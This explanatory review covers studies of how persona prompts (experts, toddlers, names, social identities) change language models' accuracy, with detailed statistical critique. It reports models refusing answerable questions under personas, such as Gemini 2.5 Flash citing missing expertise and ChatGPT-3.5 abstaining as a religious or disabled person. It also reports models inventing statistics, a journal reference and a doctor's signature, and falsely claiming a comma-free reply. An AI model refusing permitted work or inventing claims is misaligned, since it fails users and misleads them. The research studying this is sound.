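Noise can also create an apparent effect. Averaging the absolute size of the changes across questions gives a positive result even when the prompt does nothing, because random errors don't cancel. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) corrected for this in *The Illusion of Robustness*, a study of irrelevant text. They drew 20 answers per question without added text and 20 with nonsense words in front. They then repeatedly resampled the answers without added text into a mock baseline and a mock treatment, computed the same measure on those, and subtracted the result from the original measurement.

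After this correction, GPT-5.5's probability of answering correctly still changed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but its overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Gains and losses that nearly cancel are therefore not limited to very small models or to personas.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, checked whether token probabilities match how often a model gives each answer when asked repeatedly under a persona. They asked OLMo-2 7B, an open model, each question 100 times and compared the frequencies of its written answers with the probabilities from a single run. The average Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.034, with a spread of 0.025. This distance measures how much probability has to move along the ordered scale of options, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. By the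 same measure, random answers were 0.25 away from those of human respondents.

A distance of 0.034 is about as small as this check could show, because 100 random draws on an evenly split two-option question would miss the true proportion by 0.04 on average even if the token probabilities were perfect. But Lutz and colleagues used opinion questions, which have no correct answer, and told the model to reply with only one of the listed options. Their result supports using token probabilities for short, constrained answers from one model. It doesn't rule out that a persona prompt widens the gap between the option letter and the written reply on factual questions, where Wang and colleagues found much larger mismatches in older models without any persona.

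## Expert, layperson and child personas on hard exam questions

Poonia and Jain measured the effect of single words on very small models. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, working with the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, tried fuller persona descriptions on commercial models. Three of the personas know very little. The researchers wanted to test the common advice, found in guides from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to give a model a role such as a tax analyst or a "world-class Python developer".

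The study used two exams. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 four-option questions at PhD level in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the relevant field get about 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access get about 34%. The second was a set of 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each. The study tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Both companies have since released much stronger models.

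One of the twelve prompt conditions was a baseline with no added persona. Eight described a world-class expert in one field, from physics to history. The other three described people with little knowledge: a layperson "with no special training in this subject", a young child "who thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

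The layperson prompt describes only a lack of knowledge, the child prompt mentions mistakes, and the toddler prompt supplies a false belief. None of them instructs the model to limit its answers to what the persona would know. The prompts in *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) are stricter, and one includes the instruction that responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona.

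The baseline was not entirely neutral either, because the models had a standing instruction to be "a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly". This may leave less for an expert prompt to add, and it may also encourage a model to follow the toddler prompt literally. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the first report in the same series, found no evidence that removing this instruction noticeably changed average scores, but it tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and used no personas.

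### Estimating a probability from 25 answers

Basil and colleagues asked each question 25 times under each condition at a temperature of 1. If k of the 25 answers are right, k/25 estimates the probability p that the model selects the correct answer, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/25).

If the model answers a question correctly about half the time, it would have to give about seven fewer right answers in 25 tries for the drop to exceed two standard errors.

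The average over an exam is much more precise. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, treat each question's probability as a draw from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each answer as a toss of a coin weighted by that probability. For n questions with k answers each, the variance of the average score is

Var = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n

The first term reflects chance in the answers, and the second reflects chance in which questions are on the exam. If the probabilities on GPQA's 198 questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 1/2 and σ² is 1/12. The standard error is then 3.6 percentage points with one answer per question and 2.1 with 25 answers per question. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the second term, which more answers can't reduce. Comparing two prompts on the same questions cancels much of that error.

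When Zhang, Cai and Chen drew 50 answers to each MMLU-Pro question from four open models, the chances of a correct answer were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. Meincke, who also worked on the persona study, similarly says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may be right only a few times. The number of answers that count as available on these exams therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

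### Experts

No expert persona significantly raised accuracy on GPQA for any model. Matching the expert to the subject didn't help. On physics questions, for example, none of the physics, mathematics and economics experts significantly beat the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly raised accuracy for five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues count nine significant drops in accuracy.

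Nine losses are too many to be explained by the number of tests. Eleven personas on six models give at most 66 comparisons with the baseline, and at the usual 5% level, chance should make fewer than two significantly negative. But the comparisons are not independent, because each model has only one baseline. If that baseline happened to score high, several personas would look harmful at once. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) also reports losses under expert personas, on MMLU.

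Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, with gains under five expert personas on MMLU-Pro. For the engineering expert, the risk difference (the proportion correct under the persona minus the proportion correct under the baseline) was 0.089, or about 27 more correct answers out of 300 questions (95% interval 0.033 to 0.148, p = 0.002). The model lost accuracy under the toddler and layperson personas. The mixture-of-speakers account predicts this pattern, with experts above the baseline and ignorant personas below it. Interference from added text can't explain it, because every persona added text. But Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gain, and Basil and colleagues suspect the result is a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

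The lack of significant gains in the other comparisons doesn't rule out small ones. The interval for the engineering expert extends about six percentage points either side of the estimate. If the other comparisons were about as precise, a true gain of five points on MMLU-Pro would have been statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

In a newer and larger experiment, *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,488 questions from nine science tests. One prompt was a profile of the relevant profession, typically about 2,500 words long, and the baseline was "You are a helpful assistant". With the profile, the model scored 0.6 percentage points lower on average than with the baseline, with an interval from −1.5 to +0.2. It also scored 0.5 points lower than with only the profile's opening sentence, which just states the role, so the one-sentence expert prompt was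 within about 0.1 points of the baseline. Kassis works for the company that produced the profiles and had no obvious interest in finding that they don't help.

Earlier work had looked more promising. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) asked models MMLU questions in the form "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" Models scored higher when the persona was an expert in the question's field than when it was an expert in another field. But Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas* that the study had no condition without a persona. The matching expert may have raised accuracy, or the mismatched one may have lowered it. The Wharton results fit the second explanation better, at least for the newer models.

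### The layperson, the child and the toddler

On GPQA, o4-mini did worse than its baseline under all three low-knowledge personas, and GPT-4o did significantly worse under the toddler persona. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the toddler prompt reduced accuracy in four of the six models. If all four losses are significant, chance is a very poor explanation, because a prompt with no effect would produce significant losses in four or more models less than one time in ten thousand, even with two exams per model and so two chances for a false positive.

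Basil and colleagues write that the harm grows with the ignorance a persona implies. The toddler results support this, but one result for Gemini 2.5 Flash does not. The model scored higher on GPQA with the young child persona than with no persona (risk difference 0.098, interval 0.029 to 0.164, p = 0.005). The gain is equivalent to about 19 of the 198 questions and is slightly larger than Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain with the engineering expert persona.

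The child's gain may be a fluke. If personas had no real effect, a study with 66 independent comparisons would still produce a result at least this strong in favour of some persona about one time in seven. The gain does not pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0008. The engineering expert's gain does not pass either, although the same model showed four other gains alongside it. If the child's gain is real, it counts against a simple version of the mixture account, which gives no reason to expect a confused child to do better at PhD-level science.

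Pretending to be different ages had already been shown to affect a model's performance in a task that needed no stored facts. Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna-13B, an open model, play a game with two slot machines while pretending to be anything from 2 to 60 years old. Rewards rose with the imagined age up to 20 and then levelled off. The prompt listed all earlier choices and payouts, so the model had the same kind of information whether it was playing a two-year-old or an adult. This is some evidence that a child persona can make a model use information less well, although Vicuna-13B is weak by today's standards.

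### Refusals

When its persona was an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, typically on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise.

If refusals count as errors, refusing 42% of questions would lower a score of 70% to about 40%, even if the model still got 70% of the questions it answered right. Excluding refusals avoids this but can overstate the persona's accuracy, because a model that mainly refuses hard questions is scored mostly on easier ones.

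Kassis had a similar problem with missing replies. On SuperGPQA, another difficult multiple-choice exam, the baseline prompt produced correct answers to 54.0% of questions on the first attempt, against 71.6% for the professional profile, counting missing replies as errors. Most of the difference came from dropped connections to the model. After Kassis repeated the failed calls, the scores were 71.4% and 72.2%.

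A refusal still leaves the user worse off if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, a summary for business readers written with the help of generative AI, claims that Gemini "actually had the knowledge to respond" when it refused. This is plausible, since the model refused in an average of ten or eleven trials per question and answered in the other fourteen or so. But it may have refused some questions every time, and some of its answers may have been wrong. Testing the claim would require the model's baseline accuracy on the questions it refused.

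### Obeying the prompt or losing the answer

A model that scores lower when prompted to act as a toddler may just be following instructions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues would count the lower score as a success, because they argue that a relevant attribute such as education should affect performance. They call this property fidelity. To measure it, they rank personas by how well they should do and by how well they did, then compute Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal.

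They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. The accuracy of the largest Llama and Gemma models rose with the persona's education on 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant correlation. Each step up in education added an average of only 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points from bottom to top. A real difference in schooling would matter far more on these tasks. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that models told to answer as fifth-graders scored far above real pupils. If models score lower because they are obeying the persona, they usually obey it only partly.

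A wrong answer still counts as worse when it follows the prompt, so whether the model was following instructions matters mainly for what we conclude about the model. A model that answers badly when told to act as a toddler is behaving as designed, and users can avoid the problem by not asking for that persona. But if a model also loses accuracy under a persona that wasn't meant to be ignorant, such as an expert in a different field from the question, it has a defect.

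The toddler prompt could also lower accuracy by interfering with the model's reasoning, rather than by making it answer as a toddler would. A four-year-old can only guess at GPQA questions and would score about 25%. If the prompt lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the model may have guessed like a toddler in 22% of trials and answered as usual in the rest, or all of its reasoning may have become slightly less reliable. The average would be the same in both cases. A score well below 25%, excluding refusals, would be much more informative, because a model can hardly do worse than guessing unless it uses its knowledge to avoid the right option.

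In a separate test by Kassis, a persona prompt lowered scores without much sign of worse choices. An AI agent had to solve 60 bioinformatics problems by analysing data files, within limits on time and tokens. It solved 46.7% of them with a bioinformatician's profile and 56.7% without. The agent had to process the long profile again at every turn, and it hit a limit in 88 of 180 attempts with the profile, compared with 61 without it. Among the first-run attempts that finished within the limits, the success rates were nearly identical, at 87.9% and 87.8%. Kassis warns that this doesn't prove the reasoning was equally good, since the prompt affects which attempts finish.

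### Whether the right answer was available

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a persona made the model miss questions it could otherwise answer reliably. Without a persona, a model might get 95% right on half of an exam's questions and guess on the other half, getting 25% right, for an average of 60%. One persona might lower accuracy on the first half to 75% and leave the second half unchanged, so the model loses answers it had available. Another might leave the first half at 95% but make the model refuse most of the questions it used to guess on, lowering accuracy on the second half to 5%. The average drops to 50% in both cases, but with the second persona the model loses only lucky guesses.

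The choice of exams makes this problem worse. Basil and colleagues picked their three MMLU-Pro subjects partly because models scored slightly lower on them, which left more room for expert personas to help. A large set of questions that the model nearly always gets right would be better for studying losses in accuracy.

A researcher could still use the 25 baseline trials of each question to identify the ones the model can already answer correctly. One of the series' existing standards is 90% correct, or at least 23 right answers out of 25. The researcher could then measure how far accuracy on the questions that meet it falls under each persona.

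If the researcher used the same baseline trials to select the questions and to measure the fall in accuracy, the fall would be exaggerated, because some questions will reach 23 out of 25 by luck. The researcher could instead select questions with 15 of the baseline trials and measure starting accuracy with the other ten, which would require no new data.

The analysis would also need a control prompt, because trivial rewording can greatly change accuracy on single questions. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA question 100 times after "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". The average difference was not significant, but the polite version raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. They used a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding), so the effects would probably be smaller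 at a temperature of 1.

The eight expert prompts could serve as a rough control for the toddler prompt, since they also assign an identity and add a similar amount of text but don't suggest ignorance. If the model lost more accuracy with the toddler prompt than with the expert prompts, on questions it reliably answers correctly without a persona, that would come much closer to showing that the toddler persona led it to choose a worse answer. Refusals by mismatched experts would need to be handled separately, because they would lower the control's accuracy and make the toddler's effect look smaller.

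## Expert personas, irrelevant details and losses on general-knowledge tests

The Wharton researchers found that expert personas rarely raised scores on hard exams and sometimes lowered them. Those losses are hard to explain with the mixture-of-speakers account, since an expert should be at least as accurate as the ordinary assistant. One way to investigate them is to test a persona whose details are irrelevant to the question, such as a name or a favourite colour. If this persona lowers scores as much as the expert persona does, the loss comes from the added text or from having any assigned identity, rather than from what the persona is supposed to know.

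### Twelve personas on MMLU

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested six open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters, under twelve personas. Eight personas are experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and the humanities. The other four are a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a "maximally compliant" assistant. Each persona has versions of roughly 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest mathematician prompt is "You are a mathematician", while the longest describes someone who double-checks every arithmetic operation and watches for sign errors.

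For MMLU, the researchers put the persona in the system message, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, and followed it with five solved questions. They took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer. Accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. Over 14,042 questions, that is about 500 and 740 fewer correct answers.

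The paper gives these three figures without naming a model, but they are almost certainly for Qwen2.5-7B. The full results cover five of the six models, and Qwen2.5-7B's baseline there is 71.7%. The other four baselines are 68.4% or lower, and the average of all five is about 61%.

A persona improved some of the model's other scores. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and had a larger language model grade the replies from 1 to 10. With the longest expert personas, scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from text, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Each category has only ten requests, so most of these changes are within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that the science persona adds no facts but leads the model to give its answer the kind of structure that the grading model scores highly.

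The safety monitor persona had a clearer effect. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, it raised the number of refusals from 42 to 56 out of 79 prompts.

In their full MMLU results, Hu and colleagues compare relevant and irrelevant personas. They report scores for the expert matched to each group of subjects and the average over all twelve personas, which includes the writer and the safety monitor on science questions.

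| MMLU accuracy (Hu and colleagues) | No persona | Matched expert | Average of twelve personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

For every model, the matched expert and the average persona score within three points of each other. The average includes the matched expert, which narrows the gap slightly, but hardly any of the loss can come from what the persona is supposed to know. The experiment has no control prompt of similar length without an identity, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from playing a role and how much from the extra text.

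The experts were also only partly matched to the subjects. MMLU's subjects fall into four groups, and for two of them, social sciences and "other", the paper used the helpful assistant as the "expert". In the table, Qwen's whole loss under the matched expert comes from those two groups. Its scores in science and the humanities, which had actual expert personas, are identical to the baseline. The paper's text, however, reports losses in all four groups.

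Some of the larger losses probably don't reflect lost knowledge. Under the helpful assistant persona, Llama scored 68.0% on the "other" subjects but only 21.8% on the social sciences, where it had scored 77.3% without a persona. It is implausible that the same short description left the model competent in one group of subjects and below the 25% expected from guessing in another. A model would score about that low if it gave the same letter the highest probability on nearly every question. The drop in social sciences accounts for more than half of Llama's 22-point loss.

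The results for the two R1 models are hard to interpret for a different reason. These models learned from the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and normally reason before they answer, so the probabilities they give each answer letter are a poor guide to what they would answer.

Part of the loss may also come from removing the default system message. The baseline kept this message for models that had one, while the persona replaced it. Removing it without adding a persona lowered Llama's score by 4.4 points and R1-Llama's by 2.1. R1-Llama lost only 2.6 points under the matched expert, so the missing default could account for nearly all of that loss. Qwen lost just 0.4 points without its default message, and Mistral has no default, so their losses of one to five points with a persona are the most credible in the table.

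### Instruction following at the expense of recall

Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why an expert persona can make a model worse at recalling facts. They suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which takes the place of factual recall. Models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and learn to follow instructions afterwards, so on this view the persona makes the model rely on its instruction training when the question calls for what it learned in pretraining.

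Two of the paper's findings fit this explanation. Longer personas lowered MMLU accuracy more than short ones did, and models trained more heavily to obey system messages lost more of it while gaining more on safety. But longer personas also add more text, so the first finding would be expected if any added text lowered accuracy. The second relies on Llama's suspicious loss. The explanation also doesn't account for why R1-Qwen lost 18 points and R1-Llama fewer than three, when both learned from the same teacher model.

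A better test would add two control prompts of the same length as the persona prompt. One would give instructions, for example about layout, without assigning an identity, and the other would be a passage with no instructions. If the persona lowers accuracy because following instructions interferes with recall, the layout instructions should lower it about as much, and the passage should lower it very little.

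The paper illustrates the damage with a question about the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly counted only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, with a total below 3, and answered 35/36. The judge gave this answer 9 out of 10. With the mathematician persona, the same model counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3, and the judge gave that answer 1.5.

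This doesn't look like a model imitating its persona, since a mathematician who double-checks everything should be unlikely to miscount two dice. One answer under each prompt doesn't show that the correct solution was reliably available, but the ten mathematics requests together show a similar drop. Mistral's average score on them fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with the mathematician persona. The average over all twelve personas was 6.54, so the mathematician lowered the score about as much as the other personas did, as interference predicts.

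Extra text in a prompt can also improve scores. On MT-Bench, the R1 models scored higher in reasoning, coding and science with every persona, whatever its field. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt, which they think triggers more of the reasoning these models learned from DeepSeek-R1.

PRISM is their attempt to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. A model first writes requests suited to each of the twelve personas and answers each request with and without the persona. It then compares the two answers twice, swapping their order, and the persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times. The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that reproduces the persona's way of answering without the prompt. They also train a gate, a small classifier that uses the output of the network's first layer to switch the adapter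 on or off for each request. For Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of safety prompts, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%.

A persona's answers can mislead the model grading them. Before the comparison in both orders was introduced, Mistral graded each answer separately and rated the mathematician persona's answer higher in 68 of 100 cases, even though the outside judge found that this persona made Mistral's mathematics much worse. Hu and colleagues attribute the high ratings to a preference for long, step-by-step answers.

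Training the adapter without a gate lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy to 67.4%, even though the prompt contained no persona. This is some evidence against blaming the added text for the losses. However, fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can itself lower accuracy, and none of the other four models lost more than 1.3 points this way.

### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues, whose work on education levels came up earlier, ran a more direct test of irrelevant details. They set out three criteria for how a persona should affect accuracy. Write M(p, T) for a model's accuracy on task T under persona p, and M(∅, T) for its accuracy with no persona. The advantage of a persona is then

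Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

The first criterion, expertise advantage, is that this number should not be negative for an expert in the task's subject. The second, robustness, is that irrelevant details should make no difference. Its measure is the lowest advantage among a group of irrelevant personas, which should be zero. The third, fidelity, is that accuracy should follow relevant attributes such as schooling, as described earlier.

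The expert personas were one-sentence prompts such as "You are an expert in biology." In some conditions, another model wrote an expert persona for each question at three levels of specificity, for example history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. The irrelevant personas gave the model one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. The same nine models wrote out their answers to the same 27 tasks, with greedy decoding.

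Expert personas did better here than in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, they improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B never did significantly worse with an expert persona written for the question, and it improved on 37% of tasks with the middle level of detail. The least favourable result was for Gemma-2-27B, where the most specialised expert personas lowered accuracy on 22% of tasks and raised it on 11%.

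By the robustness measure, irrelevant details such as a name or colour had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually lowering performance. The largest drops approached 30 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two largest models, was among the worst affected, with colours having a significant effect in 59% of tasks.

But these percentages aren't directly comparable with the experts', because the robustness measure uses the worst of twelve names or six colours. If names and colours had no real effect, and each had an independent 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful by luck, at least one of the twelve names would appear harmful in 26% of tasks, and at least one of the six colours in 14%. Luck could therefore explain the lowest figure in the study, 14% for colours with Qwen2.5-3B, but the 59% for Llama is much too high to be explained this way.

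Luz de Araujo and colleagues also fitted a regression that avoids the problem by estimating the average effect of each type of persona across models and tasks. Names and colours significantly lowered accuracy. The two more specialised kinds of expert persona significantly raised it, while the broader ones had small positive effects that could be due to chance.

The regression suggests that an expert persona has two effects that partly cancel. Suppose that assigning any identity lowers a model's accuracy by one point, and that a model with an expert persona scores half a point higher than with a neutral prompt. The expertise would then add a point and a half, but a comparison with the neutral prompt alone would show a gain of only half a point. Even an expert persona that lowered accuracy by half a point would do better than a persona that only specified a favourite colour.

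A persona's supposed knowledge therefore has a small effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points with each step from an unrelated field to a related one to the exact field, and by 0.8 points with each step towards greater specialisation. These differences pass the irrelevant-details test because the compared prompts have nearly the same form and differ mainly in what the persona knows. The small gain with each level of education also passes. The losses that Hu and colleagues found on MMLU fail the test because the average persona lowered accuracy about as much as the matched expert did.

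It's unclear why expert personas lowered accuracy in one study and mostly didn't in the other. Hu and colleagues used personas up to a paragraph long and took answers from the probabilities the models gave to each answer letter. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used single-sentence personas and took answers from the text the models wrote. Either difference could matter, and neither team varied both.

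The results for names and colours also don't show that any extra text would lower accuracy. "Your name is Gustavo" still gives the model an identity, and a name can suggest a gender or nationality. In the GPT-5.5 experiment described earlier, putting nonsense words before a question changed the accuracy on individual questions but barely changed the average. GPT-5.5 is a far stronger model, but this result is a reason not to assume that added text always lowers accuracy.

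Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways to protect models from irrelevant details. They stated in the prompt that such details should not affect the quality of the answer, had the model answer without a persona and then revise that answer in character, and combined the two methods. This made the two largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, less sensitive to names and colours, but across all nine models the methods did not improve robustness and reduced the advantage of expert personas.

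In the revision method, the model has its own neutral answer in front of it when it answers again with a persona. Counting the cases where the neutral answer was right and the revision is wrong would come close to measuring how often personas make models give up a better answer they have available. A control would have to ask for a revision with no persona, since models sometimes change a correct answer merely because someone asks them to look again.

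### 162 roles and the best one for each question

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) looked for a persona that reliably helps, and they later updated the work with newer models. They tested 162 roles, from ecologist and lawyer to mother and stranger, on 2,410 MMLU questions. Across nine open models, no role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question without one. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama3-70B than for the smaller models, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B were insensitive to all 162.

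Roles from the same field as the question did 0.4 percentage points better than other roles. This is similar to the effect of matching fields in the later study, and again suggests that the persona's knowledge has little effect on accuracy. Accuracy also correlated weakly with how common the role word was, how closely the prompt resembled the question in meaning, and how predictable the whole text was to the model. If a persona's effect depends partly on how ordinary its wording is, two personas with equal knowledge could lead to different scores.

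Zheng and colleagues then measured how accurate the models would be with the best role for each question. Accuracy rose significantly for all four models they tried, so for many questions that a model got wrong, at least one role led to the right answer. But none of their methods for predicting the best role came close to this accuracy. Most did barely better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse.

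The ceiling is a poor measure of what a model knows because lucky guesses inflate it. A model that guessed independently among four options under each of 162 prompts would almost certainly pick the right one at least once. Real answers to similar prompts are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a correct answer under only one of 162 roles is very weak evidence that the model had that answer available.

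In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2025) choose between only two answers to each question, one with a persona and one without. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, report that this selection improves accuracy on reasoning problems. Selection can be more accurate than either prompt alone only if each prompt produces correct answers to some questions where the other fails. The paired counts of flips for single adjectives also showed answers changing in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

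### Depth, clarity and invented details

Most requests to a chatbot aren't multiple-choice questions, and on open-ended tasks an answer can get worse without becoming false. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They compared a neutral prompt, a simple expert label, and fuller role descriptions that software chose from a set of 38. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt produced them.

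| Average grade (Xiao and colleagues) | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
| Simple expert label | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Role chosen by text similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 |
| Role chosen by a language model from a shortlist | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

The simple label left accuracy unchanged, and the fuller roles lowered it by at most 0.07 of a grade. Clarity fell more, because answers in a role were longer and contained more caveats and technical terms. The neutral prompt did best on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. On requests for advice, the role chosen by a language model did slightly better than the other prompts.

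Xiao and colleagues found that a better-suited role helped a little but did not remove the loss of clarity. They did not test a deliberately irrelevant role for comparison. The accuracy grades also came from a single language model, with no check of the facts.

Ji and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks from real conversations in which a user had asked a model to take on a role. They prepared two versions of each task that differed only in the role, for instance in whether they included "as a data scientist". A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns, and a language model graded the replies against a checklist. One score measured whether a reply avoided statistics, citations, names of institutions and other specific claims that nothing in the conversation supported.

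With a role, this score fell in six of the eight models, by at most 2.5% of the scale. It was unchanged in one Qwen model and rose slightly in GPT-5.4. Of the 321 failures the researchers examined from the largest Qwen model in its role, about a third involved unsupported statistics and a quarter involved named people or institutions. The researchers did not look anything up, so an unsupported claim could still be true.

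The drop seems to occur because models wrote longer replies when they had a role, which gave them more opportunities to make things up. Among the Qwen models, whose replies grew the most, the difference disappeared after adjustment for length. Ji and colleagues reasonably count the extra length as part of the persona's effect, since the persona caused it and the user still gets the invented statistics. But a prompt that simply asked for a detailed answer might produce just as many invented statistics, and the study didn't test one.

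Some of the difference also arises because models refuse less often when given a role. In one example, a model without a role refused to write a medical case study about a named woman, partly because the request called for references to images that didn't exist. When given the role of "medical researcher", it wrote the study and later added an unsupported journal reference and the signature of a doctor at a named hospital. Its score for avoiding unsupported claims fell from 5.0 to 2.6. The refusal had earned full marks because it made no claims, much as TruthfulQA counted "I have no comment" as true.

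The largest loss was in following precise instructions. Ji and colleagues added requirements that a program could check, such as a fixed number of sentences, a required closing phrase or a ban on commas. The models met all the requirements in 75% to 89% of tasks without a role but in only 52% to 60% with one, and each model's rate fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. Adjusting for reply length made almost no difference.

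The models could evidently satisfy most of these requirements, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this loss of usefulness. The length of the text added to the prompt probably didn't cause it either, since it was often only a few words. But the study didn't test an irrelevant persona, such as a request to answer "as Gustavo", which might have reduced usefulness just as much. It therefore can't show that the expertise caused the loss.

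One of the tasks suggests how a professional role could lead a model to break an instruction. The user asked for a regular expression (a short pattern for searching text) that would find German mentions of a thirteenth month's salary, and wanted no commas in the response. With no role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction, an explanation and a note that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed, but the full reply contained four commas.

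## Social identities, political loyalties and descriptions of the user

Unlike a physicist or toddler persona, a persona such as a woman, a Christian or a lifelong Democrat implies nothing about what the model should know, at least for questions about chemistry or programming. If such a persona still makes the answers worse, the user has lost accuracy without asking for an ignorant character. The loss could come from what the model associates with that identity or from having any identity at all.

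### Nineteen identities

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 nineteen identities defined by disability, religion, race, gender or political affiliation. The model answered questions from 24 test sets: 22 MMLU subjects, a set about sports, and a set of short programming problems. The researchers used three wordings of the persona prompt, each telling the model to stay true to the identity. They ran each wording three times at a temperature of 0 and averaged the nine scores.

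The main baseline was a persona called "Human", assigned with the same three wordings as the other personas. It is a good control because its prompt has nearly the same text as the others and also assigns an identity. It scored about the same as no persona at all, so in this experiment neither the extra words nor the order to stay in character explains much of the losses in accuracy.

Accuracy was on average more than 35% lower with both the physically disabled persona and the religious persona than with the human persona. These are relative drops, so a model that scored 60% as a human would score below 39%. The religious persona's worst result was a 69% drop in college chemistry. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall loss.

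Gupta and colleagues also report that 80% of the personas did significantly worse than the human persona on at least one test set. That is a lenient standard, because with 24 test sets and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on each, a persona with no effect would meet it by luck almost half the time. But luck can't explain the results for the disabled, religious and atheist personas, which each did significantly worse on at least 83% of the sets.

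Much of the loss came from abstentions, in which the model gave no answer and cited the identity as the reason. It replied as a religious person that it lacked the expertise for a physics question, and as a Trump supporter that it was not well versed in transition metals. Yet when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the same model answered that it does not. Abstentions made up 58% of errors for the disabled persona, 49% for the religious one and 35% for the atheist, but less than 11% for personas defined by politics, race or gender.

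The disabled persona was on average a third less accurate than an able-bodied persona, and abstentions may explain nearly all of that loss. Suppose the able-bodied persona scored 65%. The disabled persona would then score about 44%, miss 56% of the questions, and abstain on 58% of those, or 33% of the whole set. If it abstained equally often on easy and hard questions, the able-bodied persona would answer about 65% of the skipped questions correctly, which accounts for about 21 percentage points, roughly the whole gap between the two personas. The result is similar for any able-bodied score between 60% and 70%.

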